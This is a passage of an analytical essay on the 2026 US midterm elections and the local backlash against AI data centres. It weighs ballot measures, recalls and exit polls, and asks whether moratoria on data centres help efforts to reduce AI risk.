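| Add a zoning review for high-impact development | 2 | 53% and 60% |
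| Require a citywide vote on very large projects (Grove City) | 1 | 54.6% |
| Require financial guarantees and limit noise (Perry) | 1 | 87% |

A 25-megawatt limit allows ordinary data centres but excludes the very large ones that AI companies want. Outside Ohio, one Maine measure paused construction for 180 days, while one in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In many places, state law also protects projects that already have approval.

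The towns that voted were not a random sample. Citizens started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so towns with organised opponents were more likely to hold a vote. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, opponents needed 212 valid signatures and got 229. But voters in these towns don't seem unusually opposed to data centres. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centres, and in the exit poll 76% of voters nationwide said they would oppose one in their community.

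These results are better evidence of what voters think about data centres than of how much they care. In an election for Congress, a voter who dislikes data centres has to weigh that against everything else. On a ballot measure nothing else is at stake, so even an opponent who hardly cares will vote "no".

The recall votes in two Ohio towns are better evidence of what an official has to fear. In Piqua, three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. A year later voters removed all three, with at least 70% voting against each. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. Both are clear cases of Arnold's traceable link, because residents knew what had happened and who had voted for it.

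### What the exit poll found

The television networks and the Associated Press shared one exit poll in 2026, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. NBC's and CBS's figures on data centres therefore probably come from the same interviews and aren't independent evidence.

Early reports disagreed about how many voters think AI will do society more harm than good. Some gave 57%, and NDTV Profit gave two-thirds. The lower figure is more plausible, because the Cato Institute lists shares of 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. All three states are more Republican than the country as a whole, so the national share could be somewhat higher, but other states would have to be very different to bring it to two-thirds.

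Twenty-three percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. Those who said "crucial" voted Democratic by 66% to 31%.

These numbers don't show that the issue won Democrats many votes. If Democrats won the national vote for the House by 52% to 45%, then about 29% of Democratic voters and 16% of Republican voters called the issue crucial, which could be true even if nobody changed their vote.

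Democrats were also more likely to call issues crucial in general. CBS News found that the cost of living was more crucial to people who voted Democratic, while immigration enforcement was more crucial to people who voted Republican. Seventy-four percent of voters called the war with Iran a crucial or major factor, and 62% of those voters sided with Democrats, according to a social media post quoted in Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026).

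### Did it move votes?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they would very likely have done well even if no data centres had been built that year. Voters who said the economy was bad backed Democrats for the House, and CBS News (2026) describes the election as a clear referendum on Trump. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision.

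The August survey comes closer to testing the effect of data centres on voting. Among people who opposed them, 48% intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, which must explain much of that gap. So the researchers compared people with the same party, ideology and demographic characteristics, and found that opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats.

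Statistical controls of this kind can rule out the simplest objection, that opposition to data centres is just another sign of being a Democrat, but not a cause that the researchers did not include. For example, among independents who match on everything the survey controls for, anger about prices could influence both their views on data centres and their votes. The two would then be correlated even if opposing data centres had no effect on anyone's vote.

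| | Angry about prices (100) | Not angry (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose data centres | 80 | 50 |
| Share voting Democratic, whatever they think of data centres | 60% | 30% |

Of the 130 opponents, 63 (48.5%) vote Democratic: 48 of the angry ones and 15 of the others. Of the 70 people who don't oppose data centres, 27 (38.6%) vote Democratic. A researcher who had not asked about prices would find a difference of about ten points between apparently similar people and might attribute it to data centres.

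Controls also can't show whether voters formed their views on data centres before or after choosing a candidate. A woman who chose Brown in June might have come to agree with him about data centres after seeing his advertisements in July. Lenz found that voters often adopt the positions of candidates they already support. To find out whether that happened here, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after the advertisements, as Lenz did.

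Two other pieces of evidence suggest a small effect. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis Christian Britschgi cites in Reason.

Britschgi nonetheless thinks it was a data-centre election. He suggests that the advertisements failed because Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't set themselves apart on the issue. This is the problem of $d_{\text{AI}}$ again, and Ohio is a good example. Democrats may also have used the issue most in places where they were struggling. Britschgi adds that 3% of voters in an October NBC poll called data centres the country's most important issue, up three percentage points from 2024, and that anger about data centres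 fed the wider anger about prices.

The Cato Institute answers "maybe" when it considers whether AI affected how people voted. It accepts that AI was a factor for many voters, particularly in certain races, but concludes from the issue's low rank in the polls that it did not define the election. Cato has an interest in this conclusion because it opposes most regulation of AI. Those who called the issue decisive also had an interest in their conclusion, since they were often campaigners against data centres. Keith Durkin, whose institute at Ohio Northern University had surveyed the state, has less at stake. He told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to attribute any candidate's defeat directly to data centres.

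Nationally, the evidence fits Cato's reading better. In a race as close as Ohio's, data centres could have made the difference, but nobody has shown that they did. Legislators may still act as though they did, because the Republican committee had warned them in August to draw that conclusion if Husted lost.

### What officials did next

Most of the announcements after the election were about data centre construction. Ohio's governor-elect, the Democrat Amy Acton, supports a moratorium until legislators agree on safeguards (Hafeez, *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers*). The volunteer group Conserve Ohio, which had drafted many of the local bans, asked legislators for a 12-month moratorium and plans to put a statewide limit of 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause.

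Hinojosa had promised a moratorium on new permits until the Texas legislature could pass protections. After winning, she told CNN that she did not hate data centres, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". She takes office on 19 January 2027, and most laws the legislature passes in the spring won't take effect until September. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that developers were rushing to get approvals before she arrived. The tax exemption looks more vulnerable, since 23 state senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, back a bill to repeal it.

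Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local votes when he called for a national ban on data centres. Greg Casar said the new House majority must prioritise protecting people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Democrats can issue subpoenas without Republican help, but they can't pass a law without it. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill that got them.

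### Does a fight over buildings help with extinction risk?

Some politicians have joined the two subjects. Jon Ossoff, who was re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He turned a remote danger into a complaint about rich men, which may reach people who would ignore the danger by itself.

A moratorium could reduce the risk most directly by slowing AI down. Companies need very large data centres to train their most capable models. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. If enough places refused to host data centres, training would become slower and more expensive. But a company that loses a site in Ohio can look for one in another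 state or abroad. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia around the time of the election.

A building moratorium also doesn't regulate models. It treats a data centre that stores hospital records the same as one that trains a system able to escape its developers' control, if both use enough electricity. A company that already has its data centres can train any model in them without a safety test or an incident report. National Law Review expects existing sites to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents, so the limits may favour the companies that built first.

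The cases of Husted, Abbott and the recalled commissioners may help safety legislation indirectly, because they gave other politicians a reason to distance themselves from the AI industry. A legislator who no longer wants the industry's support may find it easier to vote for safety tests. Brad Carson of Public First told Miller and colleagues that politicians in both parties would have to be critical of technology by 2028.

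However, a company can satisfy most of these voters without making AI any safer. On 5 November, OpenAI said it would pay the full costs of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and introduce new plans to protect the environment. If it keeps those promises, people who objected to bills or the loss of water will have less to be angry about. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the ban in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. Only the 13% who distrust AI and the industry have an objection that improving the data centres can't address.

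A legislator has the same option. Suppose nearly all of her voters' anger about AI is about a building site. If she votes for a moratorium on data centres, they will think of her as tough on the industry, and she can vote against safety tests without losing any of them. Safety advocates would have to persuade those voters that the tests are part of the same fight, which is a separate task from making them angry about a data centre.

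Linking the causes also carries some risk of dividing voters by party. The best-known winners who ran against data centres were Democrats, and Trump sided with the industry, which looks a little like the split over climate change around the time of Gore's film. The important difference so far is that Husted and Abbott, both Republicans, moved away from Trump and towards the opponents of data centres as the backlash grew, so Republican voters in Ohio and Texas heard from their own side that the complaint was reasonable.
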